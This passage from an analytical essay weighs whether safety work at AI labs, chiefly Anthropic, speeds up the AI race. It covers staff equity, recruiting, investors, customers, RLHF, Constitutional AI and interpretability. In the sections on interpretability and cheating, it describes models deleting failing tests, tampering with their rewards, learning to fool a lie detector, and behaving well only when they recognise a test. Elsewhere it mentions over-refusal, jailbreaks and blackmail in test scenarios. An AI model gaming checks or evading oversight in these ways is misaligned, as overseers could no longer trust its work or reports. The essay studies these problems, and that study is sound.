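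Paying safety staff cash worth as much as their shares would be better than expecting them to give up the shares. Shares are a large part of their pay, and Carlsmith worries that lower pay would push good researchers towards jobs making models more powerful. Cash would avoid that, though staff could still fear for their salaries if they caused trouble. Anthropic's stock market listing may help a little. Chughtai thought shares were less of a problem at companies whose staff could readily sell them, since a researcher who has sold hers has less to lose from a delay or from resigning.

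Working at a lab can also limit what people say in public. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve his public writing about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also informally tells the communications staff what he plans to write about AI. He still expects some friction and social pressure, and says he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as much as he wanted.

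Carlsmith was a well-known writer when he made this arrangement, and a less prominent recruit might not get the same terms. Chughtai found that the rules differed greatly between labs, and that informal pressure could matter even where the rules were loose. A researcher who thinks PauseAI does good work might hesitate to say so in front of her manager. Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon suggests that Anthropic lets staff speak quite candidly about the danger, at least if they are senior.

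## How a reputation for safety brings in staff, money and customers

A safety researcher can also speed up the race by improving her employer's reputation. Suppose the alignment researcher joins Anthropic and publishes three good papers on catching deceptive models. An engineer at Google reads them, decides Anthropic is the only lab where he could work with a clear conscience, and goes there to train larger models. The papers also reassure a hospital's lawyers, who approve a contract for Claude.

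If this happens often, safety hires do much more to accelerate the race than their job descriptions suggest. How often it happens depends on how much of Anthropic's strength comes from its reputation for safety, and the evidence differs for staff, investors and customers.

### Why people join and stay

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to compare how well AI labs kept their staff. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, against 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

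These figures are weaker than they look. People write their own LinkedIn profiles and sometimes get the dates wrong. SignalFire also advertises its data to the startups it wants to invest in, so striking findings are good for its business. And the 80% must describe very few people, because anyone who had spent two years at Anthropic by the end of 2024 had joined by the end of 2022, when the company had roughly a hundred employees. Those early recruits were probably more committed to its mission than the thousands who came later.

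Zeki Data, a British firm, has newer and more detailed figures, based on public information compiled in August 2026 about 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left. OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3, and by the third quarter of 2026 DeepMind was hiring about 2. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

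A fast-growing company makes more hires per departure than a slow-growing one, even if both are equally good at keeping people. Suppose every lab loses a tenth of its researchers each year. Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022, so for every 100 people it would have to hire 162 over the year, or about 16 for each person who leaves. DeepMind has grown by 27% a year, so it would hire 37, or fewer than 4 for each departure. Anthropic would look more than four times as attractive by this measure. Its actual ratio of 22 suggests that it does lose fewer people than most labs, but growth probably explains much of the gap.

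These figures don't show why people moved. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's lead to researchers' freedom, flexible working, a lack of office politics and engineers' liking for Claude, and does not mention safety. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that their colleagues were leaving because of low morale, frustration at Google's position in the race, large cash offers, and shares in companies that had not yet gone public. DeepMind had also made it harder for researchers to publish.

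John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-predicting system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most modern language models, had announced a move from DeepMind to OpenAI two days earlier. Since only one of them chose the company known for caution, DeepMind's problems may explain the departures better than Anthropic's virtues do.

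Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's mission helps it attract and keep staff. Coxon said Anthropic's reputation for safety had drawn him there, and Amodei says the same of many recruits. In summer 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He said his staff were staying anyway.

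They may have stayed for the mission, but staying was also a good investment. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion that August, and a year later it was planning a listing at around $2 trillion. The data don't show whether an engineer refused Meta on principle or because he expected his shares to soar.

Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about this too. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) describes how the company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had answered honestly that he would not be happy. Others will have worked out what the interviewer wanted to hear, especially since some applicants reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching. Anthropic was offering senior software engineers base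 salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, so candidates had plenty of reason to give that answer whatever they believed.

A reputation for safety was probably the main attraction for many people who joined Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, when it was small and had no product. It may still be the deciding factor for someone choosing between two similar offers. But Anthropic now also offers high pay, valuable shares and some of the best models in the world, which would attract many engineers even if they thought it no safer than OpenAI.

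### From worried donors to ordinary investors

Anthropic's early backers included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both of whom had ties to effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, who called himself an effective altruist and later went to prison for fraud, invested $500 million through his cryptocurrency firm FTX. These investors may also have hoped for a profit, but they seem unlikely to have put so much into a new lab with no product if its founders had shown no interest in safety.

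Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Claude 3, then among the best models in the world, had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. FTX's investment could have covered that with at least $200 million left over. But Amodei expected frontier models trained that year to cost about $1 billion, and the trend pointed to $10 billion for the next generation. Few people worried about AI could invest that much, so Anthropic needed investors who had other reasons to fund it.

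| When | Money raised | Where it came from | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before FTX failed in 2022 | $500 million | FTX | Perrigo |
| By mid-2024 | More than $7 billion in total | Amazon, Google and others | Perrigo |
| August 2025 | $13 billion in one round | Private investors | Kahn |
| By October 2026 | $141 billion in total | All investors so far | Mowshowitz |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Stock market listing | CBS News |

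The 2025 figure comes from *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a Fortune magazine profile by Kahn (2025), which reports that Amazon committed $8 billion and Google invested $3 billion. Both companies had commercial reasons to invest, since Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips they design, and Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud business. A reputation for safety may have made Anthropic a more comfortable partner, but Amazon would have wanted a strong model to sell in any case.

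Safety had probably stopped being the main draw for investors by 2023. In that year's pitch to them, Anthropic promised a model far more capable than any available. In March 2024 a group of investors bought most of FTX's stake, so even the shares from the years of effective altruist funding had largely changed hands. In 2025 Amodei explained to employees why he was reluctantly seeking money from Persian Gulf states, writing that "No bad person should ever profit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

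By 2026, some investors may have seen Anthropic's commitment to safety as a drawback. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some might value its shares lower because the company has a duty to balance profit against humanity's long-term benefit. Axios expected most large institutions to buy into all the big AI companies anyway, in which case they would not be choosing Anthropic for its caution.

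Anthropic told investors on the cover of its prospectus that its legal structure reflected its commitment to safety. But Mowshowitz thinks the rest of the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic sounds as much like a normal company as possible. Its lawyers may have preferred that tone regardless of what investors wanted. Still, a company that expected caution to attract investors would have had good reason to advertise its sacrifices.

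*Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes Anthropic's pitch as a paradox because the company says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. An investor who cares only about returns can easily accept this pitch, since it gives the company a moral reason to do what would make the investor money anyway.

### What customers are paying for

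Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to CNBC's figures from the amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). If customers chose Claude because they trusted the company, its reputation for safety would be bringing in money for a great deal of computing power.

Nick Johnston, who manages technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic. Customers in finance and health care in particular thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Many businesses also believed Claude was harder to trick into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech, and Kahn notes that independent safety tests supported this belief. Johnston is not a neutral source, because Salesforce is an investor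 in Anthropic.

These customers wanted a secure product, so they would have a good reason to switch to OpenAI if it released a model that leaked less, even if OpenAI had a worse safety grade. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers preferred Claude because they trusted it "to just work", meaning that it followed instructions and rarely made things up. Safety research may well have helped make Claude reliable, but the customers were paying for the reliability, not the research.

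Most of the named customers in Kahn's profile gave reasons for choosing Claude that had little to do with safety. Figma, a design software company that had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, chose Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude wrote better code. It kept OpenAI and Google models for other features. IBM liked Claude's ability to work with old programming languages that banks and insurers still depend on. Novo Nordisk, a drug company, tested several models before building a system around Claude that cut the time to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes.

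Microsoft is an even better example, because its heavy investment in OpenAI gave it a financial reason to prefer OpenAI's models. It still switched to Claude for some spreadsheet and presentation work because Claude did it better.

In late 2025 businesses were paying considerably more for Claude than rival models would have cost them. They could in principle have been paying extra for a careful developer, but Claude had also led most public tests of coding ability until shortly before then. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the business market, ahead of OpenAI with 25%. OpenAI disputed those numbers. Even if they were right, they would not show how much of Anthropic's share came from trust in the company and how much from the quality of the code Claude wrote.

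The summer of 2026 offers a rough way to separate the effect of a reputation for safety from that of model quality. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, which Mowshowitz estimates was 45% more than in the second. Together with first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that implies growth of roughly 150% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown largely on how good Anthropic's models were compared with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra model impressed them. Anthropic's reputation for safety had not obviously got worse, and its grade from the Future of Life Institute had not changed.

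Growth fell sharply while the reputation stayed about the same, which suggests that quality matters more than a reputation for safety. This evidence is limited, because growth slows as companies get bigger and some of the slowdown may have been seasonal. Anthropic also lost some business over the data retention dispute, though in that case a safety measure drove customers away.

Customers can also leave easily. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, calculates that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. A software firm that pays this way can send half its work to a cheaper model next week. It might stay a little longer with a company it trusts, but probably not if its programmers keep complaining about the code the model writes.

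### What the reputation costs

Anthropic has also lost business because of its principles, most visibly with the US government. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI for national security. They later fell out over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

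In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk". This label threatened Anthropic's sales to other customers as well as the original contract. An aircraft manufacturer that sells to the Pentagon, for example, might stop using Claude to write software for fear of losing its own military business.

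Anthropic challenged the designation in court. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By the time Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, it had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

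Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ended. It said customers might delay buying Claude, decide against it or demand extra protection in their contracts. Some may have done so, but the effect on total sales seems to have been small. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, soon after Trump's order. The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, well under 1% of Anthropic's current revenue.

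The refusal probably made Anthropic's reputation more believable, since a company that cared only about its image could have improved it more cheaply. But a lab can refuse to build autonomous weapons and still develop its next model as fast as it can. An engineer who joined because he admired the refusal would have learned something about Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, but almost nothing about how the company would behave in a race.

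The Pentagon dispute was one of several conflicts between Anthropic and Washington. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company in 2025 of exaggerating the danger of AI to win rules that suited it. The administration also disliked its support for California's AI safety law. Stanciuc lists the political risks that Anthropic described to investors, including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Officials might also treat its staff less favourably in visa decisions, which would make it harder to recruit from abroad. Anthropic told investors that it nevertheless expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

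Investors knew all this and still bought the shares three weeks later. Political hostility may become expensive if officials carry out more of these threats, but so far it has not stopped Anthropic from raising money.

### New to the field, or taken from rivals?

Any people and money that a reputation for safety attracts will speed up AI only if they would otherwise have gone somewhere other than frontier AI. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic may change which lab leads, but the field still has the same number of engineers. Hiring someone who had been designing payment systems or teaching physics adds an engineer to the field.

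Coxon had already worked at OpenAI, so he moved from one frontier lab to another because of Anthropic's reputation. The quarter of people leaving DeepMind who chose Anthropic were mostly in the field already. But SignalFire found that AI labs also hired heavily from large technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and the payments firm Stripe. Many of those recruits were probably new to frontier AI, though some would have joined OpenAI if Anthropic had not existed.

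Even a hire from another AI lab can add someone to the race to build general AI. Jumper had spent years at DeepMind working on proteins, so if he now works on making Claude more powerful, Anthropic has brought a Nobel laureate into that race. DeepMind might have moved him into it anyway, however, since it had already moved some of his AlphaFold colleagues to projects connected with Gemini, its rival to Claude.

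An example with invented numbers shows the rough scale. Suppose 2,500 of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data work at Anthropic, and 500 of them came mainly because of its reputation for safety. Suppose 300 of those 500 would otherwise have worked at another of the ten companies. The reputation would then have added the other 200 to the total, an increase of about 1%. If 1% more staff made the whole field 1% faster, dangerous AI that was otherwise two years away would arrive about a week sooner. The true effect could be smaller, because labs also need chips, or larger, if the 200 included a few exceptional researchers.

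Hiring from a rival can indirectly increase the number of people in the field. If Anthropic hires ten engineers from DeepMind, DeepMind has ten jobs to fill and may raise its pay. Higher pay attracts people from universities and other industries. Across the companies Zeki studied, research and engineering hiring has grown by about 23% a year since 2022, so the labs have brought in new people as well as hiring from each other. But much of that growth would have happened without Anthropic, because of ChatGPT's success and the money that followed it.

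Anthropic's early money was probably new to frontier AI. Moskovitz might have given his share to charity, and although Tallinn had backed DeepMind years before, he had no obvious reason to put the same sum into OpenAI. Amazon's billions are harder to classify, because Amazon was training its own models and without Anthropic might have spent more on those, or rented the same chips to somebody else. Google could have used its chips for Gemini. If investors put a fixed share of their savings into AI, investing in Anthropic leaves less for OpenAI. But if Anthropic's growth persuades them to put in more, the whole field gains, and over a few years chipmakers can build the factories to supply it.

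Customer sales divide in a similar way. When Figma uses Claude for a feature it would otherwise have built with an OpenAI model, revenue moves between competitors. A hospital that would not have trusted any other AI company brings new money into the industry. Reputation is therefore likely to matter more for acceleration than the share of sales it wins suggests, because the customers who care most about safety are also the most likely to have otherwise bought no AI at all.

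Reputation probably had its largest effect at the beginning. Without early investors who feared AI and early staff who trusted the founders, Anthropic might never have trained a model good enough to interest Amazon. If so, the people who funded and joined the company then share some of the credit or blame for everything it did later.

A safety researcher who joins today has much less influence of this kind. Anthropic already has a reputation, thousands of employees and more than $100 billion, and few engineers or banks will choose it because of one more paper. Withdrawing her support might not weaken the company much either. Even Coxon's widely read resignation did not prevent Anthropic's record stock market listing ten weeks later.

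## When safety research makes better products

Safety research can help a lab compete even if none of its customers care about safety, because customers and alignment researchers often want the same behaviour from a model. RLHF, which trains AI on people's judgements, is the best-documented example.

### How RLHF works

Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text, which isn't the same as answering a question. If someone types "How do I fix a leaking tap?", the model may add three more questions about plumbing, because many web pages contain lists of questions. The model has learned about taps, but nothing in pretraining rewards it for giving that information.

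Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this in GPT-3:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second AI system, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer.
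3. GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns people's choices into scores. If it gives answer A the score *r*(A) and answer B the score *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 50%. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. The lab can then score far more answers than it could pay people to read.

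### From backflips to ChatGPT

This way of scoring comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind the simulated backflips. Christiano, Leike and their colleagues, including Amodei and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, pointed out that nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg, and that an AI trained on a bad formula may get a high score without doing what anyone wanted. They connected this to wider fears about AI whose goals differ from people's.

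The paper's method was meant from the start to be both safer and more useful. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, which made human feedback practical for the most advanced systems of the time. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of someone's time.

Five years later the commercial value was much clearer. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the full-sized model was trained the same way, the contractors preferred it to the original 85% of the time. This extra training took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, improving the alignment of existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

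The safety results were more mixed. When the model had to answer using only a text it was given, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of bias. It also usually obeyed harmful requests, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. RLHF had given users more control over the model, including users who wanted to do harm.

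OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods and slightly different data. It came out in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January. Labs still train models on people's preferences, but since 2024 they have also relied heavily on having models practise long problems.

### Was working on RLHF a mistake?

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after ChatGPT appeared. He mainly argued that researchers can't make much progress on the hard problems of alignment until somebody has built the basic solution. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. RLHF let people study those failures, such as a model learning to mislead its judges, in real systems.

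RLHF also provided components for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge work too difficult to check alone. That March, Anthropic similarly said that its work on Constitutional AI would have been impossible without RLHF.

Christiano thought the harm was small because developers could instead have trained models to imitate good answers, which he believed worked nearly as well. He "wildly" guessed that everything he did on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought capability overhang would have cancelled most of the benefit of holding RLHF back.

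Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use. OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate good answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen showed only modest differences. One commenter who had tried ChatGPT and the earlier model found ChatGPT much better at conversation. Comparing the two models is useful, but OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between them.

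In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved so aggressively that Habryka considered it commercially unviable. He cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF could determine whether a chatbot is commercially viable. But another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not.

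Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka's $10 billion was only 2–5% of the $200 billion to $500 billion he counted as yearly investment in AI. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

In the invented figures used for one hire, a year's delay removed 2 percentage points of risk from a total of 25. By the same figures, if RLHF brought dangerous AI forward by eight weeks, it added about 0.3 points of risk and would need to remove a little over 1% of the total danger to offset that. If it brought dangerous AI forward by only three days, removing a thousandth would be more than enough. Someone who thinks RLHF was a real step towards controlling powerful AI could therefore accept Habryka's estimate and still approve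 of the work, while someone who thinks it only made models more polite could object even if they accepted Christiano's.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how soon others would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought the OpenAI team under John Schulman, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, and that Anthropic, the only other lab to have set up RLHF, had largely the same people. He would have been more impressed if a lab with no connection to Christiano's circle had done so.

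Another critic argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right that this is a false dilemma, but his point about timing applies to the harm as well as the benefits, because getting RLHF a year early gives safety researchers an extra year to use it and companies an extra year to sell it.

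Christiano conceded that most of the research that was supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the model size that debate would need by a factor of about a hundred. This supports the best argument against the early work, which is that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models. RLHF still has some value for safety, but much of that benefit came later than its inventors expected, while the commercial benefit came quickly.

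### Constitutional AI and character training

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI partly to fix problems with RLHF. In the Fortune interview *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei explained that another copy of the model checks the model's answers against a set of written principles, and training then pushes the model towards answers that fit them better.

Writing the principles down helps safety because people can read them and argue about them. With RLHF, a model's values are hidden in thousands of individual choices by human raters, and nobody can say exactly why it prefers one answer to another. A model may not follow written principles, but researchers can test whether it does.

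Anthropic gained a better product too. Many of its early customers were businesses that wanted a predictable model. RLHF can also make a model refuse too often, since contractors may rate any harmless answer highly, even a useless one. Amodei said Constitutional AI tended to do better on delicate questions. In his demonstration, somebody asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The RLHF model gave a confused answer, while the model trained with Constitutional AI identified the question as a joke.

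A clip that a chief executive plays at a conference is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how much revenue the method brought in. Anthropic gave a better reason to think Constitutional AI sped up development in 2023, when it named the method's reduced need for human feedback as an early example of AI helping to speed up AI research. Contractors need time to read and rank answers, whereas a lab can run another copy of the model whenever it has spare chips.

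*Character training* applies the same idea to a model's personality. Developers try to give the model stable traits, such as honesty and concern for the user, that will guide it in situations their rules don't cover. The constitution that Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on describes such traits. If character training succeeds, a model that finds a way to deceive its developers might not use it.

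People also like talking to a model with a consistent personality. By early 2023, Character.AI had impressed users with chatbots that stayed in character. But commercial and safety goals can conflict here, because an honest model has to tell some users that their business plan is bad, and a flattering model may keep more users.

It is hard to tell whether a model's good character extends beyond ordinary conversation. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that all the language models it tested became much less safe when people deliberately tried to make them misbehave, despite good results on standard tests. Most customers will never put a model under that kind of pressure, so a lab can get most of the commercial benefit of a pleasant character well before it gets the safety benefit.

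### Interpretability and cheating

*Interpretability* research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. It could reveal that a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, which is hard to discover from its answers alone. Anthropic classes such work as "alignment science", meaning research into whether a model is really aligned. It classes RLHF and Constitutional AI as "alignment capabilities", meaning methods that train models to behave better.

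The benefit to the product is less direct. Mapping a few thousand features inside Claude won't make a bank pay more for it, but engineers might use the map to find and fix the cause of a particular mistake. The safety benefit is also uncertain. Ellen, the critic of Anthropic's founders, argues that researchers have explained only small parts of models under artificial conditions, and that presenting this work as a solution made building larger models look safer.

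How a lab uses interpretability may matter more than how much it learns from it. Suppose researchers build a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. If they use it only to check the finished model, a warning is evidence that the model is lying. But if they train the model to pass the detector, the model may learn either to tell the truth or to lie in ways the detector misses. A commenter on Christiano's post expected this kind of training to make a model look more truthful to the detector than it was. The lab could then sell a model with an excellent honesty score after losing one of its best ways to check whether the model is honest.

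Research on stopping models from cheating has the most obvious commercial value. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to fix a program so that it passes ten tests, and the AI deletes the two tests it can't pass. The programmer wanted working software and will pay for a model that doesn't do this. Safety researchers worry that a model rewarded for cheating in training will also cheat when the consequences are much worse. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test in 2026, so a model that ignores the limits of its task can already do damage outside it.

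The commercial fix may not give researchers the safety they want. Another commenter described an experiment in which an AI learns to tamper with the source of its own rewards. The researcher, Alice, adds a penalty whenever the AI gets close to doing so, and the tampering stops. Her colleague Bob still worries that a more capable AI could learn about its surroundings in ways that look harmless, then combine what it learned into a plan that the penalty doesn't catch.

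Alice's fix would still be good for business, because today's customers would get a model that cheats less. Counting how often a model deletes tests is easy, so the evidence for that benefit can be strong. The same count is weaker evidence about safety, because a model that has stopped cheating and one that cheats only where nobody looks could get the same count.

### The *Safetywashing* study

If safety and usefulness improve together, a company can train a more powerful model and advertise the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easy this would be. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that later published the statement against Anthropic.

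They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They then combined each model's results into a single capability score, a weighted average that captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally, they compared the models' order on that score with their order on each safety benchmark, a standard test that is supposed to measure safety. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

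*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models keep the same order except that the top two swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. A correlation of 0 means that the two orders have no consistent relationship, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
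| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
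| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a company could do better on them just by training a larger model. But larger models also tended to be more sycophantic and to know more about weapons, so greater capability did not make models safer in every respect.

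The MT-Bench result applies directly to RLHF, because alignment is very hard to separate from usefulness if it means giving answers that people prefer. The sycophancy result is better news for character training, because it suggests that making models larger won't by itself make them honest with users.

Ren and colleagues measured benchmarks, not research projects, which limits what their study can show about a particular project. A training method might make a model much more truthful without making it any better at mathematics, even though the two usually improve together across models. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. Researchers designed some of the tests for other purposes. For example, QuALITY, which they use in experiments on supervising AI, is a hard reading test.

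The models in the 2024 study are also old now, and there were only 26 of them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small sample can mislead. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour by AI agents seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%, but the correlation was 2% when the sample grew to 18 models. Some of the weaker correlations in the 2024 study could also be due to chance, though the strongest probably aren't.

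The same researchers showed that the scoring rule also affects how closely a safety test's results track general knowledge. In the R-Judge test, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. The correlation between models' general knowledge and their scores was 71% when the score counted both missed unsafe behaviour and false alarms, but 16% when it counted only how often they recognised safe behaviour. On the test's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

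One of their results supports the original study's warning about capability. More knowledgeable models did better at customer service tasks but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and the scenarios were artificial, but the pattern is what we would expect if customers' demands fix some kinds of misbehaviour but not others.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One popular test of bias, BBQ-accuracy, had more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model, so a company could appear to have reduced bias when it had mainly improved reasoning.

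### A test for sorting research

These studies suggest a practical way to judge a research project before joining it. Someone considering the work can ask:

1. **If the model and the computing budget stay the same, what does the method improve?** Suppose one method cuts a model's rate of secret sabotage from 4% to 1% and raises its coding score from 60 to 61. Another cuts sabotage from 4% to 3.8% and raises the coding score from 60 to 75. The first mainly adds safety, and the second mainly adds capability.
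2. **Would a larger model have the problem anyway?** If the problem usually disappears as models improve, solving it now mostly gives companies a better product sooner. Problems that persist or get worse are a better use of a safety researcher's time.
3. **Would a company that didn't care about catastrophes pay for this?** If so, somebody will probably do the work before long, and rivals will be quick to copy it.

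Answering the first question requires a good measure of usefulness, which should include whatever customers are paying for. Users liked GPT-3 far more after RLHF, even though it did slightly worse on some standard academic tests, a loss that OpenAI called an "alignment tax". Those tests alone would have suggested that RLHF made the model safer but less capable.

By these standards, RLHF in 2022 mainly added capability, although it also gave alignment researchers something to build on. Constitutional AI is more evenly mixed, because it can stop a model from refusing harmless requests, which looks more like product work, and can also prevent behaviour that customers would never notice, which looks more like safety work. Removing information about biological weapons from a model is one of the clearest cases of safety work, since larger models tend to contain more of this information and hardly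 any customer will pay for a model that contains less.

A project can also speed up the race if it gives a lab a reason to build a stronger model to study. Most safety research doesn't seem to need one. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* rated safety papers by how much they depended on capable models, and found that the share needing frontier models fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. But more capable models often helped, and the share needing frontier models was higher among the most cited papers, at 7.3%.

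The alignment researcher's idea for catching models that behave well only during tests does well on the second question if more capable models are better at recognising tests. It also does well on the third, because customers whose work always gets done have little reason to care how the model would behave unobserved. The first question depends on how Anthropic uses her method. If the company uses it to train away every fault, it may get a more reliable product, but one that has learned to pass her test. Before she accepts, she could ask whether Anthropic would keep one version of the test out of training and use it only to decide whether a finished model is safe to release.

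## What race models and experiments predict

The earlier worked example assumed that a careful lab makes every developer hurry, and that this raises everyone's risk by a fifth, a figure that was only a guess. Game theorists have tried to derive such effects from simplified races in which each developer decides how careful to be and responds sensibly to the others. These models help show which facts would make a careful competitor helpful or harmful, though they can't predict what OpenAI will do next month.

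### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a more careful team needs more capability to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' AI does no harm.

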